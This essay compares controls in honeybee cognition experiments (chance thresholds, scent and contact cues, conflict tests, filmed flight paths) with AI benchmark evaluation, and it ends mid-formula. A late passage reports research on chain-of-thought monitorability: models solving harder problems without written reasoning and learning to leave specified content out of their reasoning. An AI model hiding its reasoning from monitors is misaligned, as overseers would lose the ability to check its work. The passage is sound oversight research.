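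Giurfa and colleagues are not convinced by the wasp result, because the wasps could move freely during training and nobody measured how long they spent on each colour. A wasp that quickly learns that A is always safe will spend little time on B when the two appear together, so it will get few shocks there. B may then have a better record than D even if the wasp has not learned an order. The free-flying bees in the 2004 study did have a better ratio of reward to penalty with B than with D, so reward history could have explained a preference for B if they had shown one. The result is promising, but a repeat should measure each wasp's exposure to the colours during training.

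Honeybees can transfer a matching rule from odours to colours, but they fail to put five items in order. Wide transfer of one rule is therefore poor evidence of success on another kind of task. It is less clear whether honeybees are uneven in the strict sense, because nobody has shown that the two tasks are equally difficult, and ordering five items demands more memory.

### How many correct choices are enough?

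In the size experiment, the experimenters recorded each bee's first 20 choices in each test. A bee that guesses between two equally likely options will get 10 right on average, but it will sometimes do much better by luck. The exact binomial test gives the probability of guessing at least *k* correctly out of 20:

P(at least *k* correct) = [C(20, *k*) + C(20, *k*+1) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2²⁰

Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* of the 20 choices are correct, and 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, is the number of possible sequences of right and wrong choices. Of these sequences, 60,460 contain 14 or more correct choices, a probability of about 0.058, and 21,700 contain 15 or more, a probability of about 0.021. By the usual threshold of 0.05, a bee needs at least 15 correct choices to show that it was doing more than guessing.

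A test that requires at least 15 correct choices out of 20 misses many bees that have learned something. A bee with a true accuracy of 75% will pass only about 62% of the time. A bee can also pass by guessing. If ten bees all guess, there is a 19% chance that at least one will pass.

Experimenters therefore look at groups. Most of the bees that saw blue stars probably scored too low individually to rule out chance, but an average above 60% across ten bees is hard to explain by chance. Their 200 choices still shouldn't be treated as independent, since a bee that happens to like one star may keep returning to it, so Avarguès-Weber and colleagues gave each bee one score and compared the ten scores with the 50% expected by chance.

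The same arithmetic applies to an AI model answering 20 questions with two options each. With four options, a guesser averages five correct answers, and nine are enough to pass the 0.05 threshold. Asking one question 20 times does not give 20 independent results, just as 20 choices by one bee do not count as results from 20 bees.

### Transfer tests for AI models

An evaluator could use the same four grades with an AI model. Everything in the table's AI column is a proposal except the shuffled alphabet, which Mitchell and Lewis used with older GPT models.

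| Grade | Example from insects | Counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| New example | Yellow squares of new sizes | The same puzzle with other names or numbers |
| New feature | Blue stars after yellow squares | Letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet |
| New kind of stimulus | Gratings after colours | A rule taught with letters, tested on musical notes written as text |
| New sense | Colours after odours | A rule taught in text, tested on images |

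A language model's training data probably include many kinds of puzzle that use letters, notes and images, so the evaluator would do better to invent a rule, teach it with a few examples in one form and test it in another. As with the bees, the evaluator should compare the score on new material with the score on the material used for teaching.

A model can answer a question correctly but fail a close variant of it. For example, it might answer 97% of questions correctly on a single try, but get all five versions of a question right only 86% of the time.

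The drop to 86% could come from random errors or from dependence on particular wordings. A model that errs at random on 3% of answers would get all five versions of a question right about 86% of the time, even if the wording made no difference. If the model depends on particular wordings, it would fail on the same variants repeatedly. To tell which is happening, an evaluator would need to run each variant several times and check whether the errors cluster on particular variants.

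The violet stars are a useful comparison for tests that use images. A model may have learned the rule and still fail because it misreads the image, so the evaluator should first ask it to describe the image.

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues have already used transitive inference, a task from animal research, as a case study for language models in *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (2025). The disputes about bees and wasps suggest some precautions. The evaluator could invent five names and state four facts, such as "Dax is heavier than Wug", in a shuffled order, so that a preference for the name mentioned last does not produce the right answer. The names corresponding to B and D should each appear equally often as the heavier and the lighter of a pair. The evaluator should also ask about the four stated facts, because a wrong answer about B and D is weak evidence of failed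 inference if the model also gets B and C wrong.

A leading model in 2026 would have little difficulty with five items. A longer chain, with the facts scattered through a long document, would be more informative because the evaluator could find out at what length the model starts to fail and whether it first loses the facts or the order of the items.

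## Removing cues the experimenter did not intend

A transfer test with new shapes and colours can't show that a bee has transferred what it learned if the bee can smell which feeder to choose. Scent is then an unintended cue, a feature of the test that lets a subject answer correctly without the ability being tested. Clever Hans's questioners gave him such a cue through their facial expressions. In bee experiments, the cues have included scent, touch and the layout of the maze, and researchers still disagree about whether any experiment on number has removed them all.

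### Scent, touch, side and reward

A bee can leave scent on a surface it visits, and the scent may later guide it back. When Guiraud and colleagues repeated the above-and-below experiment, they threw away each printed pattern after one use and cleaned the feeding tubes between trials. For *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (2021), MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues washed the displays, the landing platforms and the board behind them with 70% ethanol after every visit.

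Guiraud and colleagues found a less obvious cue in a pilot study with two bees. In the 2011 version of the task, the sugar tube stuck out into the maze. High-speed film showed bees brushing the tube with their antennae as they flew past, which was enough for them to detect whether it held sugar. The contact was too brief to see with the naked eye or on ordinary video, so an experimenter would have recorded only the landing that followed and mistaken it for a choice between patterns. Guiraud and colleagues replaced the tube with a small recessed one, which a bee could check only by landing and putting its head inside.

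This leak may have raised the training scores in 2011, when bees reached about 80% correct. In the repeat, even the successful bees averaged only 66% over their last ten trials. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so the gap is only suggestive. The leak can't explain the results of the 2011 transfer test, because neither feeder held sugar during that test.

Guiraud and colleagues moved the reward between the arms, and excluded two of their 21 bees because the rewarded pattern had mistakenly stayed in the same arm three or more times in a row. Choosing the arm by coin toss before each visit would not prevent such runs, since ten tosses have about an 83% chance of including three or more identical results in a row.

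But a limit on runs can also create a cue. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which side gets the reward, but overrules the coin whenever it would put the reward on the same side for a third visit in a row. The reward then changes sides on about two visits out of three, so a bee that always tries the side that had no sugar on the previous visit will score about 67% without looking at the patterns. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing a sequence in which the reward changes sides about half the time.

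Leaving sugar out of a test stops the bee from learning the answers during the test, but the bee may give up. It also has a reason to try the other pattern once it has found only water at the right one, so a long test may understate what it learned. Guiraud and colleagues recorded both the first choice and all choices made in 45 seconds.

People who score the results can also bias them if they know which answer to expect. MaBouDi and colleagues gave the video files coded names so that whoever counted a bee's choices didn't know which rule it had learned.

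### Claims about zero and arithmetic

These precautions are fairly easy to take once someone notices the problem. Unintended cues are much harder to remove from tests of number, because they are part of the pictures themselves.

Bees that have learned to choose the card with fewer shapes also prefer an empty card to a card with one shape. Howard and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees* that the bees placed zero at the low end of the number scale, and compared this understanding with that of African grey parrots, monkeys and preschool children.

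The following year the same group reported, in *Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction* (2019), that bees could learn to add or subtract one. They described the controls in a companion paper, *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* (2019). At the entrance to a Y-maze, a bee saw between one and five shapes, all blue or all yellow. Blue meant the correct arm would show one more shape, and yellow meant one fewer. The 14 bees started at chance and averaged about 80% correct after 100 trials. The tests used new shapes in new arrangements.

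The wrong option could be higher than, lower than or the same as the number at the entrance. After three yellow shapes, the correct option was two, and the wrong one might be one, three or four. A bee that chose the option most like the sample at the entrance would choose wrongly when the options were two and three, and a bee that chose the lower number after yellow would do so when they were one and two.

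Howard and colleagues say this ruled out both shortcuts, but a shortcut can fail on some trials and still produce a good score. If the alternatives one, three and four came up equally often in this example, "after yellow, choose the lower number" would be right two times out of three. The bees did better than that, reaching 80% at the end of training, but the most informative figure would be their score on only the trials where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

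The psychologists Shaki and Fischer criticised the work on similar grounds. According to the review *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* (2021), they argued that the training may have rewarded some choices more than others and that the transfer tests were not demanding enough. They wanted tests in which different sums had the same answer, such as 4 − 1 and 2 + 1, so that experimenters could compare addition and subtraction fairly. Howard and colleagues replied that they had used thousands of different patterns and controlled for total area, density, arrangement and the space the shapes covered.

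### Why number never changes alone

Suppose a card shows *n* identical black squares with sides of length *s*. Their total area is *A* = *ns*², and the total length of their edges is *L* = 4*ns*. If the experimenter keeps the area constant, each square must have sides of √(*A*/*n*), which gives

*L* = 4√(*nA*).

Four squares have twice as much edge as one square of the same total area. If the experimenter instead keeps the total edge length *L* constant, the total area of *n* squares is *L*²/(16*n*), so four squares cover a quarter of the area that one does. The experimenter therefore can't change the number of squares while keeping both total area and total edge length constant.

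Using different shapes lets an experimenter match total area and total edge length across different numbers of items, but it can introduce a new cue. Four squares with 1 cm sides have a total area of 4 cm² and a total edge of 16 cm. A single rectangle with the same area and edge would be about 7.5 cm long and 0.5 cm wide. A bee could then learn to associate long, thin shapes with small numbers.

Other properties also change with number. Spatial frequency measures how finely light and dark alternate across a picture, so narrow stripes have a higher spatial frequency than broad ones. Adding shapes usually adds alternations. The convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the shapes, and it tends to grow with more shapes. MaBouDi and colleagues measured the pictures from the 2018 study and found that total area was constant, as intended. But the number of shapes correlated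 with edge length (0.93), spatial frequency (0.92) and convex hull (0.44), where 1 means that two quantities always rise together.

An empty card has no edges, no convex hull and no alternation of light and dark. A bee that had learned "choose the card with less edge" would pick the empty card over a card with one shape, just like a bee that understood zero. Although the empty card was new to the bees, it could not show whether they were following the edge rule or understood zero.

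Varying these properties at random during training is a partial remedy. The psychologists Leibovich and Henik tried it with adult humans, using dot patterns in which other visual properties had little or no correlation with number. Those properties still accounted for half of the variation in people's responses.

### Setting number against the other cues

In a conflict test, the intended rule and the unintended cue give different answers, and the experimenter sees which one the subject follows. This works even if the two give the same answers throughout training.

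MaBouDi and colleagues trained 20 honeybees with the 2018 pictures, half to choose the picture with more shapes and half the one with fewer. Each bee trained until it got at least eight of ten consecutive choices right, which took 41 choices on average. In an unrewarded test with a new shape, the bees followed the rule 71% of the time. Without further tests, these results would have been taken as another demonstration of number learning.

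In one of two further tests, every card had two shapes, but some cards had more edge, a larger convex hull and a higher spatial frequency. A bee using number would have had no preference. But bees trained on "more" favoured the cards with higher values of these properties, and bees trained on "fewer" favoured the cards with lower values. Across the two groups, bees followed the non-numerical properties in about 67% of their choices.

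The other test was a conflict test, with two shapes on some cards and three on others. This time the cards with two shapes had more edge, a larger convex hull and a higher spatial frequency. The bees chose by those properties rather than by number about 63% of the time. MaBouDi and colleagues had three groups of experimenters run the study, in Finland and China, and the country made no difference to the results.

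This is strong evidence that these bees relied mainly on something other than number. It is weaker evidence that they had learned nothing about number, because a conflict test shows only which cues the bees follow when cues disagree. The bees could have had some sense of number that the other cues overrode, since three against two is a fairly hard comparison for a bee and the three competing properties all favored the same choice. Because those properties agreed, the test also can't identify which of them the bees used.

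MaBouDi and colleagues warn against testing one property at a time, because an animal may have learned several and may switch to another when one is missing. In earlier work, they showed bumblebees ten cards at once, including pairs that had the same number of shapes but differed in edge length, area or convex hull. The bees showed no preference within the pairs, so they did not seem to be using those properties. They might still have judged the cards by how long it took to scan all the shapes. MaBouDi and colleagues want the minimum standard to be a combined test of this kind, along with varying the properties during training.

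They also recommend tests across senses, since three tones and three squares share no edge length or convex hull. In one experiment, monkeys watched and heard a mixed series of shapes and tones, then chose the picture whose number of squares matched the total number of shapes and tones. If a bee passed a similar test, its success would be much harder to explain by cues other than number.

### The case for number after 2026

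In reply, *Stimuli that fit* (Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues, 2026) defends the view that bees respond to number. It argues that earlier analyses measured spatial frequency in a way that did not suit a bee's eye. Bees see mostly coarse patterns, but the analyses left out the low spatial frequencies, which describe broad areas of light and dark. This may have created a misleading correlation between spatial frequency and number. When Zanon and colleagues recalculated the pictures' properties using the frequencies that bees can perceive, cards with more shapes no longer consistently had more visible detail (ScienceAlert, *Bees actually can count, new study suggests*).

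The principle is a good one because an unintended cue matters only if the subject can detect it, and a measurement based on human vision may include cues that a bee can't see or miss ones that it can. Zanon and colleagues conclude that the bees' choices reflect "true numerosity processing" rather than a response to spatial frequency.

The recalculation is less persuasive as an answer to the two tests by MaBouDi and colleagues. Their bees preferred some two-shape cards to others, which number can't explain. If spatial frequency wasn't responsible, edge length or convex hull could have been. Zanon told an interviewer that the choices fit number better than overall size, shape, arrangement or occupied space (Giusti, 2026, *The Math Skills of Honey Bees*). But new measurements of the pictures can only show which cues were available, and finding out which ones bees use requires testing bees.

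In *A numerical bias in honeybees* (2026), bees learned to tell two items from four. In one version, the four items also had more area and edge, and in the other they had a larger convex hull. When tests then separated number from these properties, most bees relied on number. Some bees were more flexible and followed the other properties when the cues conflicted.

The result conflicts with the 2021 finding, but the two are fairly easy to reconcile. Telling four items from two is easier than telling three from two, so number may have been a stronger cue in the newer experiment. The bees also differed from one another, which a group average would have hidden. On present evidence, at least some honeybees can use number, and whether they do depends on the other cues in the pictures. The preference for an empty card remains weak evidence that bees understand zero.

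*An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* (2022) reports another experiment, in which bees saw the same number on both sides. They went left or right depending on how that number compared with the one from training. Because the two sides were identical, no visual difference between them could have guided the choice. However, a bee could still have compared the total edge length with what it remembered, unless edge length was the same in training and test.

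Zanon describes the bees' number sense as a fast estimate that needs no counting. The phrase "abstract numerical reasoning", which Popular Science's *Honeybees understand basic math* quotes from the paper, seems too strong for such an estimate.

### Many choices from few subjects

Even an experiment without unintended cues can mislead if the experimenter treats repeated choices by the same animal as independent evidence. Suppose ten bees have learned nothing, but each prefers one of two patterns and always chooses it. By luck, seven prefer the correct one. If each bee makes 20 choices, 140 out of 200 are correct. The chance of doing that well by guessing on 200 independent trials is less than one in ten million. But only the ten bees' preferences are independent, and the chance that at least seven of them favor the correct pattern is about 17%.

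The error here is false independence. Experimenters can correct it by giving each bee a single score, as in the size experiment, or by using a statistical model that allows for differences between bees, as MaBouDi and colleagues did.

Both remedies require the experimenter to know which bee made which choice. Giurfa criticises a bumblebee experiment by Brown and Sayde (2013) in which this was impossible because a whole colony shared the arena. A few keen foragers could have made most of the choices, and no later analysis could show which bee made each one. Bees that share an arena might also follow one another or each other's scent, so choices by different bees might not be independent. Giurfa argues that learning occurs in individuals and that experimenters should measure it in individuals.

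### Word cues in AI benchmarks

Benchmark questions can leak answers through their wording. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) looked for such leaks in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects such as law, moral judgment, spatial reasoning and formal logic. For each benchmark, they trained a simple program on some of the questions and their answers. It gave each word or pair of words a weight for or against each answer and added up the weights. Some versions instead used general features of the text, such as how easy it was to read. The program could not reason about law or logic, so if the wording leaked nothing, it should have done no better than chance on the remaining questions.

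Pacchiardi and colleagues scored it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the proportion of answers the program got right and *P*ₑ is the proportion it would get right by chance. A kappa of 0 means the program did no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect score. For a benchmark with two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.2 corresponds to 60% correct and 0.6 to 80%.

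Kappa was above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. On two of them, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial relations, it was above 0.6. On others it was close to zero or negative, so it is possible to build a benchmark with little leakage of this kind.

AI models don't necessarily use a leak in the questions, just as bees don't necessarily follow edge length when it correlates with number. To check, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared how language models did on the questions that the simple program got right and on those it got wrong. They had results for 44 models from 11 families, though not for every model on every benchmark. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the questions the program got right.

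The evidence for this difference is only moderate. None of the results were significant at the 0.05 level after correction for multiple comparisons. The predictable questions may also have been easier for a model with the intended ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that experiments that change the questions are needed to settle it.

Earlier researchers had run such experiments on older models. Niven and Kao found that BERT, a language model from 2018, did well on a test of argument comprehension partly by using the word "not". When they altered the questions so that such words no longer pointed to the right answers, BERT did poorly. This was a conflict test, though they didn't call it one. Gururangan and colleagues removed the part of each question needed to answer it, and a trained model still beat chance.

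Today's models are far stronger than any of these and may rely less on crude word cues. But the leaks Pacchiardi and colleagues found are in the questions, so a better model doesn't remove them. A high score on a benchmark with such leaks is still ambiguous, even if the model could have passed a sound one.

### Which controls carry over

Pacchiardi and colleagues note that animal researchers routinely vary and balance their test material, and that AI evaluators had only recently begun to do so. The table's more specific pairings are inferences from the bee work.

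| Leak in bee experiments | Control | Counterpart in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Scent from earlier visits | Fresh or washed displays | Clear files and notes left by earlier runs |
| Antennal contact with the feeder | Recessed feeder | Keep answers and scoring code where the model can't open them |
| Preference for one side | Irregular order, with sides swapped in tests | Shuffle the options and ask again in a different order |
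| Sugar during tests | Unrewarded tests | Give no feedback on answers, and start each test in a new session |
| Edge length and other properties that change with number | Conflict test | Rewrite questions so that telltale words point to the wrong answer |
| Repeated choices by one bee | One score per bee | One score for each set of questions built from the same template |
| Chance differences between individual bees | Test many bees | No ready counterpart for a single model |

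The last row is a real gap because copies of one model all have the same training history, so testing more of them adds no new subjects. Models from the same developer may also share data and methods, so the 18 OpenAI models in the 2024 study may amount to fewer than 18 independent subjects. A developer could train several models from different random starting points, but doing so at the largest scale would be very expensive.

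AI evaluators also lack a short list of properties to check, like the one bee researchers have for pictures of black shapes, which includes properties such as area and edge length. A paragraph of text has too many features to list that could happen to correlate with the right answer. A developer can run a simple word-counting program on a new benchmark and rewrite the questions whose answers it predicts, but this removes only the cues that the program can detect.

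Evaluators should also measure cues in the form the model receives, as Zanon and colleagues did for the bee's eye. Language models process text as tokens, which are often fragments of words. Pacchiardi and colleagues searched for cues in tokens as well as whole words, but they used the tokens of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Other models divide text differently, so an evaluator would ideally repeat the search with the tested model's own tokens.

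## Recording how the subject reaches its answer

Even in a test with no unintended cues, two bees can make the same choices for different reasons. In the above-and-below task, a bee that compares the positions of the two shapes lands at the right feeder, and so does a bee that checks only the lower shape. Collecting more choices doesn't help to tell them apart, as Bayes' rule shows:

P(*R* | choices) / P(*L* | choices) = [P(*R*) / P(*L*)] × [P(choices | *R*) / P(choices | *L*)]

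Here *R* is the hypothesis that the bee uses the relation and *L* the hypothesis that it uses the lower-shape rule. If the two rules make the observed choices equally likely, the last fraction is 1 and the odds between the hypotheses don't change, however many choices the bee has made.

To get evidence for one rule over the other, the experimenter needs to observe something that the two rules predict differently. A teacher who suspects a pupil of copying can give that pupil a different exam paper or watch the pupil during the exam. Transfer tests and conflict tests are like the different paper, while filming a bee on its way to the feeder is like watching the pupil.

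### Filming bees in the maze

Guiraud and colleagues repeated the 2011 experiment over three summers and filmed it at 120 frames a second with two cameras above the maze entrance. They watched every training visit at one-eighth speed, so the 46 hours of footage took 368 hours to view, and noted the order in which each bee approached the upper shape, the lower shape and the feeder.

Each bee took between 8 and 16 hours to finish training and testing. The analysis included 19 bees. Another 37 started but did not finish, because they stopped returning or bad weather interrupted them.

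A bee counted as a learner if it chose correctly on at least 60% of its last 20 visits and on at least 70% of the visits in one of the two blocks of ten. Eleven bees passed, four of the nine rewarded for "above" and seven of the ten rewarded for "below". Those eleven chose correctly on an average of 66% of their last ten visits, compared with 49% for the eight that failed.

The criterion is lenient, since a bee that only guessed would meet it about 21% of the time. If all 19 bees had guessed, four would have passed on average, so the 11 passes are good evidence that some bees learned. But one or two of the 11 may have passed by guessing.

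The unrewarded test with a new target is a partial check. The learners' first choices were correct 63.6% of the time, which is 14 out of 22 at two tests per bee. Guessing would do at least as well about one time in seven. Guiraud and colleagues used a different calculation and report the result as just significant. The touches over the full 45 seconds are better evidence. Learners made 59% of their touches on the correct pattern, compared with 51% for the other bees.

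### What the flight paths showed

Each possible strategy predicts a different flight.

| Strategy | Expected flight | What the bees did |
|---|---|---|
| Compare both patterns from the decision chamber | Enter the correct arm first | Learners did so on about 54% of visits, not significantly above chance |
| Compare the two shapes close up | Inspect one shape, then the other, then land | After the first inspection, the next stop was a feeder in 58% of cases |
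| Find the cross and check for empty space | Go to the cross first, wherever it is | Usually went to the lower shape, whether or not it was the cross |
| Inspect only the lower shape | Go to the lower shape, then land or leave | Went to the lower shape first in 64% of cases |

Thirteen of the 19 bees strongly preferred one side of the maze, so their choice of arm often had little to do with the patterns. Across all the bees, the first choice of arm was correct on 470 of 950 visits, or about half.

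The bees' behavior inside the arm was more revealing. Bees that learned the task chose the feeder about 95% of the time when they had entered the correct arm. When they had entered the wrong arm, they left without trying its feeder 19% of the time, and 28% of the time in the last ten visits. Bees that failed the task did so only 6% of the time.

Guiraud and colleagues conclude that the learners reduced a problem about relations to a simpler one, whether there was a cross at the bottom. The footage fits this account better than the others in the table, but not closely. A bee that reliably followed the lower-shape rule would leave nearly every wrong arm, but even late in training the learners stayed and tried the wrong feeder about 72% of the time. They may have only partly learned the rule, or found it easier to taste the liquid than to fly to the other arm.

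The unsuccessful bees also went to the lower shape first, about as often as the learners, so going there first is a general habit and doesn't show that a bee has learned the rule. An earlier study found that bees learn only the lower half of a pattern when that half is enough to solve the task, which makes it more plausible that the learners ignored the upper shape. But a flight path shows only where a bee went, and a bee hovering in front of the lower shape may still have the upper one in view.

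Guiraud and colleagues suggest that one bee had begun to use the relation, because it chose the correct arm from the decision chamber in nine of its last ten visits. A guessing bee would do this well about 1% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 19 guessing bees would is about 19%. This bee had also done better than average earlier in training, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Even if it wasn't guessing, it didn't need the relation, because a bee that can see the patterns from the chamber could check from there for a cross at the bottom.

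### How the changed apparatus affects the comparison

The repeat differed from the original in several ways besides its cameras and recessed feeders. Guiraud and colleagues left off the maze's transparent lid, which would have distorted the film. The 2011 experimenters used fresh patterns only in the tests, so scent may have helped their bees during training. The colonies, weather and light also differed.

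These changes could explain why eight bees failed when all the 2011 bees had reportedly learned. They also limit what can be inferred from the footage about the original bees, which nobody filmed in this way. In 2011, just under 70% of touches in the unrewarded transfer test were on the correct pattern, compared with 59% for the learners in the repeat. The 2011 bees had neither sugar nor old scent to guide them in that test, so they had learned something about the patterns, perhaps better than the bees in the repeat did. They may have used the lower-shape rule more consistently or used another rule.

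The repeat therefore doesn't refute the claim that the 2011 bees learned "above" and "below". Filming bees in both versions of the maze during the same summer would show whether the apparatus changes their strategy.

### Is scanning a trick?

Flying up to a shape to inspect it is an ordinary way for a bee to gather information, much as people move their eyes around a picture. A bee could also scan both shapes in turn and then compare their positions, so scanning is compatible with using the relation. A bee takes the shortcut when it stops after checking one shape.

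Stopping there is also sensible, because the cross was the reference shape on every training visit and inspecting the other shape would have taken time without helping the bee. The lower-shape rule counts as a solution if the experimenter only wants to claim that the bee can find sugar in this maze. It isn't evidence that the bee learned a rule about "above" that would work with any two shapes.

Guiraud and colleagues add that bees might first inspect shapes close up, then switch with longer training to a faster strategy that works from a distance. An experiment that stops after 50 visits would miss the switch, so it would be worth filming the successful bees for another 50.

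### Asking AI models to state their rule

Evaluators can ask a language model what rule it used to reach an answer, though they can't film it approaching the answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models for their rules on ConceptARC, the coloured-grid puzzles that Mitchell's group gave to both models and people. The 480 test grids cover 16 concepts, including "inside and outside" and "above and below".

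They tested three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the text version, each grid was an array of numbers representing colours. In the image version, the models received pictures, as the human participants had. The models sometimes had access to Python, a programming language, and o3 ran at both low and medium reasoning effort. Every reply had to contain a rule in words and a finished grid.

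The researchers then sorted the rules by hand, according to whether each one expressed the intended idea, fit the puzzle's example grids in some unintended way, or did not fit them. When four of the researchers independently sorted a sample of 192 rules, pairs agreed on an average of 85% of the rules, with a kappa of 0.70.

The table gives the results at medium effort with Python. The last column refers to the text version for the models and to images for people.

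| Solver | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 27.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 18.6% |
| People | Not tested | 73% | 7.3% |

o3 scored slightly higher than people, but for more than a quarter of its correct grids, it gave a rule that missed the intended idea or did not fit the examples.

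One of these rules closely resembles what the bees did. In a puzzle about "above and below", the solver had to notice that some cells of a second colour were out of place. o3's rule instead began with the colour with the largest code number. The numbers were arbitrary labels, but the out-of-place colour happened to have the higher number in both examples. Like the cross in the maze, this feature stayed the same across the examples, so the solver could use it instead of the intended relation.

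The comparison with people is less certain than it appears in the table, because about 19% of people's correct grids came with a rule that was missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving these grids out raises the human figure from 7.3% to 8.9%. If people had used an unintended or wrong rule for all of them, the figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but better records of people's rules would remove the doubt.

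People also saw colours rather than numbers, so they couldn't have used the number codes. Nobody has tested whether people given the text version would use them. Beger and colleagues reply that they are challenging the claim that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstraction. The models' rules are evidence against that claim whether or not people would use the codes too.

Beger and colleagues do not call an "unintended" rule incorrect if it fits all the examples, and it may just be one that the human puzzle designer did not think of. But such rules seem to carry over less well to new grids than intended ones. In the text version, o3's grid was correct about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. Some of this gap may arise because harder puzzles produce both odd rules and mistakes.

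When the puzzles were presented as images, counting only correct grids would have understated how often the models found the intended rule, whereas it overstated this in the text version. o3 stated the rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours.

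Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the text puzzles. The overall percentages hardly changed, but the rule a model stated for a given puzzle fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. Because a stated rule is evidence about one attempt, an evaluator needs several attempts to describe how a model usually solves a puzzle.

### How far to trust a stated rule

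A bee's flight path is part of how it makes its choice, whereas a model's stated rule is a self-report written on request. The model could reach its grid in one way and describe another.

Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it. In the text version, the two matched in 98% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's, and the figures for images were similar. Because the rules matched incorrect grids as well as correct ones, the researchers consider them reasonable guides to how the models solved the puzzles.

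This is useful evidence, especially for the incorrect grids. If a strange rule leads to a particular wrong grid and the model produces exactly that grid, the rule probably influenced its answer. A match is much less informative for correct grids, because the intended rule and an unintended one often lead to the same grid, and the check then can't show which one the model used. The reply format also put the rule before the grid, so the model may have made the grid agree with a rule it had just written.

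Mitchell, a co-author of the study, writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that the rules a model states are "only a first approximation" to an explanation of why it gave its answer.

A model's chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers, looks more like a flight path. When a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing anything down, the text must contain at least some of the reasoning behind the answer. The range of such problems is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening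 faster than the institute had expected.

One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model in the test solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

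Tests on a wider range of tasks support the same conclusion. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks to estimate how long people take on tasks that a model completes with 50% success without written reasoning. The figure was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and had roughly doubled every year since 2019 for frontier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's figure on the same tasks is probably 15 to 40 minutes. It also reports that Astra did much better than earlier models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles are closely related to those in ConceptARC.

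Models are also gaining control over what they write. AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because they were told to do this, the result doesn't show how often models leave things out unprompted. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase this control, and that models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing anything down.

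Written reasoning is weakest as evidence on short puzzles like those in ConceptARC, which their designers made easy for people. A current model may be able to solve many of them without writing anything, so a step missing from its text may still have been part of its solution. Most tests borrowed from bee research would also be short. This doesn't show that the reasoning a model writes is usually false.

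Evaluators can check a stated rule without relying on the model's own account. Beger and colleagues began to do this by replacing the ten numbers that represent colours in ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "@". The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, but GPT-5.2's score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. This suggests that the model depended on the numbers, although rows of punctuation may also have been harder for it to process.

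Shuffling which number stands for which colour would distinguish between these explanations, because the grids would still look familiar. In the "above and below" puzzle, giving the out-of-place colour a lower number should change o3's answer if o3 relied on the largest number, but not if it stated that rule while using the intended one.

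## Building the simplest model that passes

A film of a bee's flight path doesn't show what happens in its brain. To find out how complex a mechanism must be to pass a test, researchers can build the simplest one that might pass and run it through the same trials as the bees. They then compare its final scores, learning speed and mistakes with the bees'. A model that matches on all three is a better candidate for how bees solve the task than one that matches only on scores.

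Cope and colleagues criticise an earlier model of delayed matching to sample for differing from bees in two ways. The model learned to match and transferred the rule to new stimuli, but it needed only three trials, while bees need 60. It also assumed that certain neurons fire more when a picture is repeated, but recordings from bees show that they fire less.

### A circuit that detects repetition

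Cope and colleagues based their own model on the mushroom bodies, the main learning centre of the insect brain. Most of the neurons there are Kenyon cells, and each picture activates a different set of them. The model matches a picture to the sample in four steps:

1. The bee sees the sample at the entrance, and a set of Kenyon cells fires.
2. If the same picture appears in one of the arms, the same cells fire again, but more weakly. In real bees this drop can reach 50%, even without any reward. The model multiplies the cells' activity by 0.7.
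3. A few inhibitory neurons add up the activity of all the Kenyon cells. A new picture produces enough activity to make them fire, and a repeated one doesn't.
4. When these neurons fire, they suppress the "go" neurons, which make the bee choose the picture in front of it.

Reward changes the strength of this suppression, *w*. Each time the model chooses a new picture, *w* changes by

Δ*w* = −0.03 × (*R* − 2/3),

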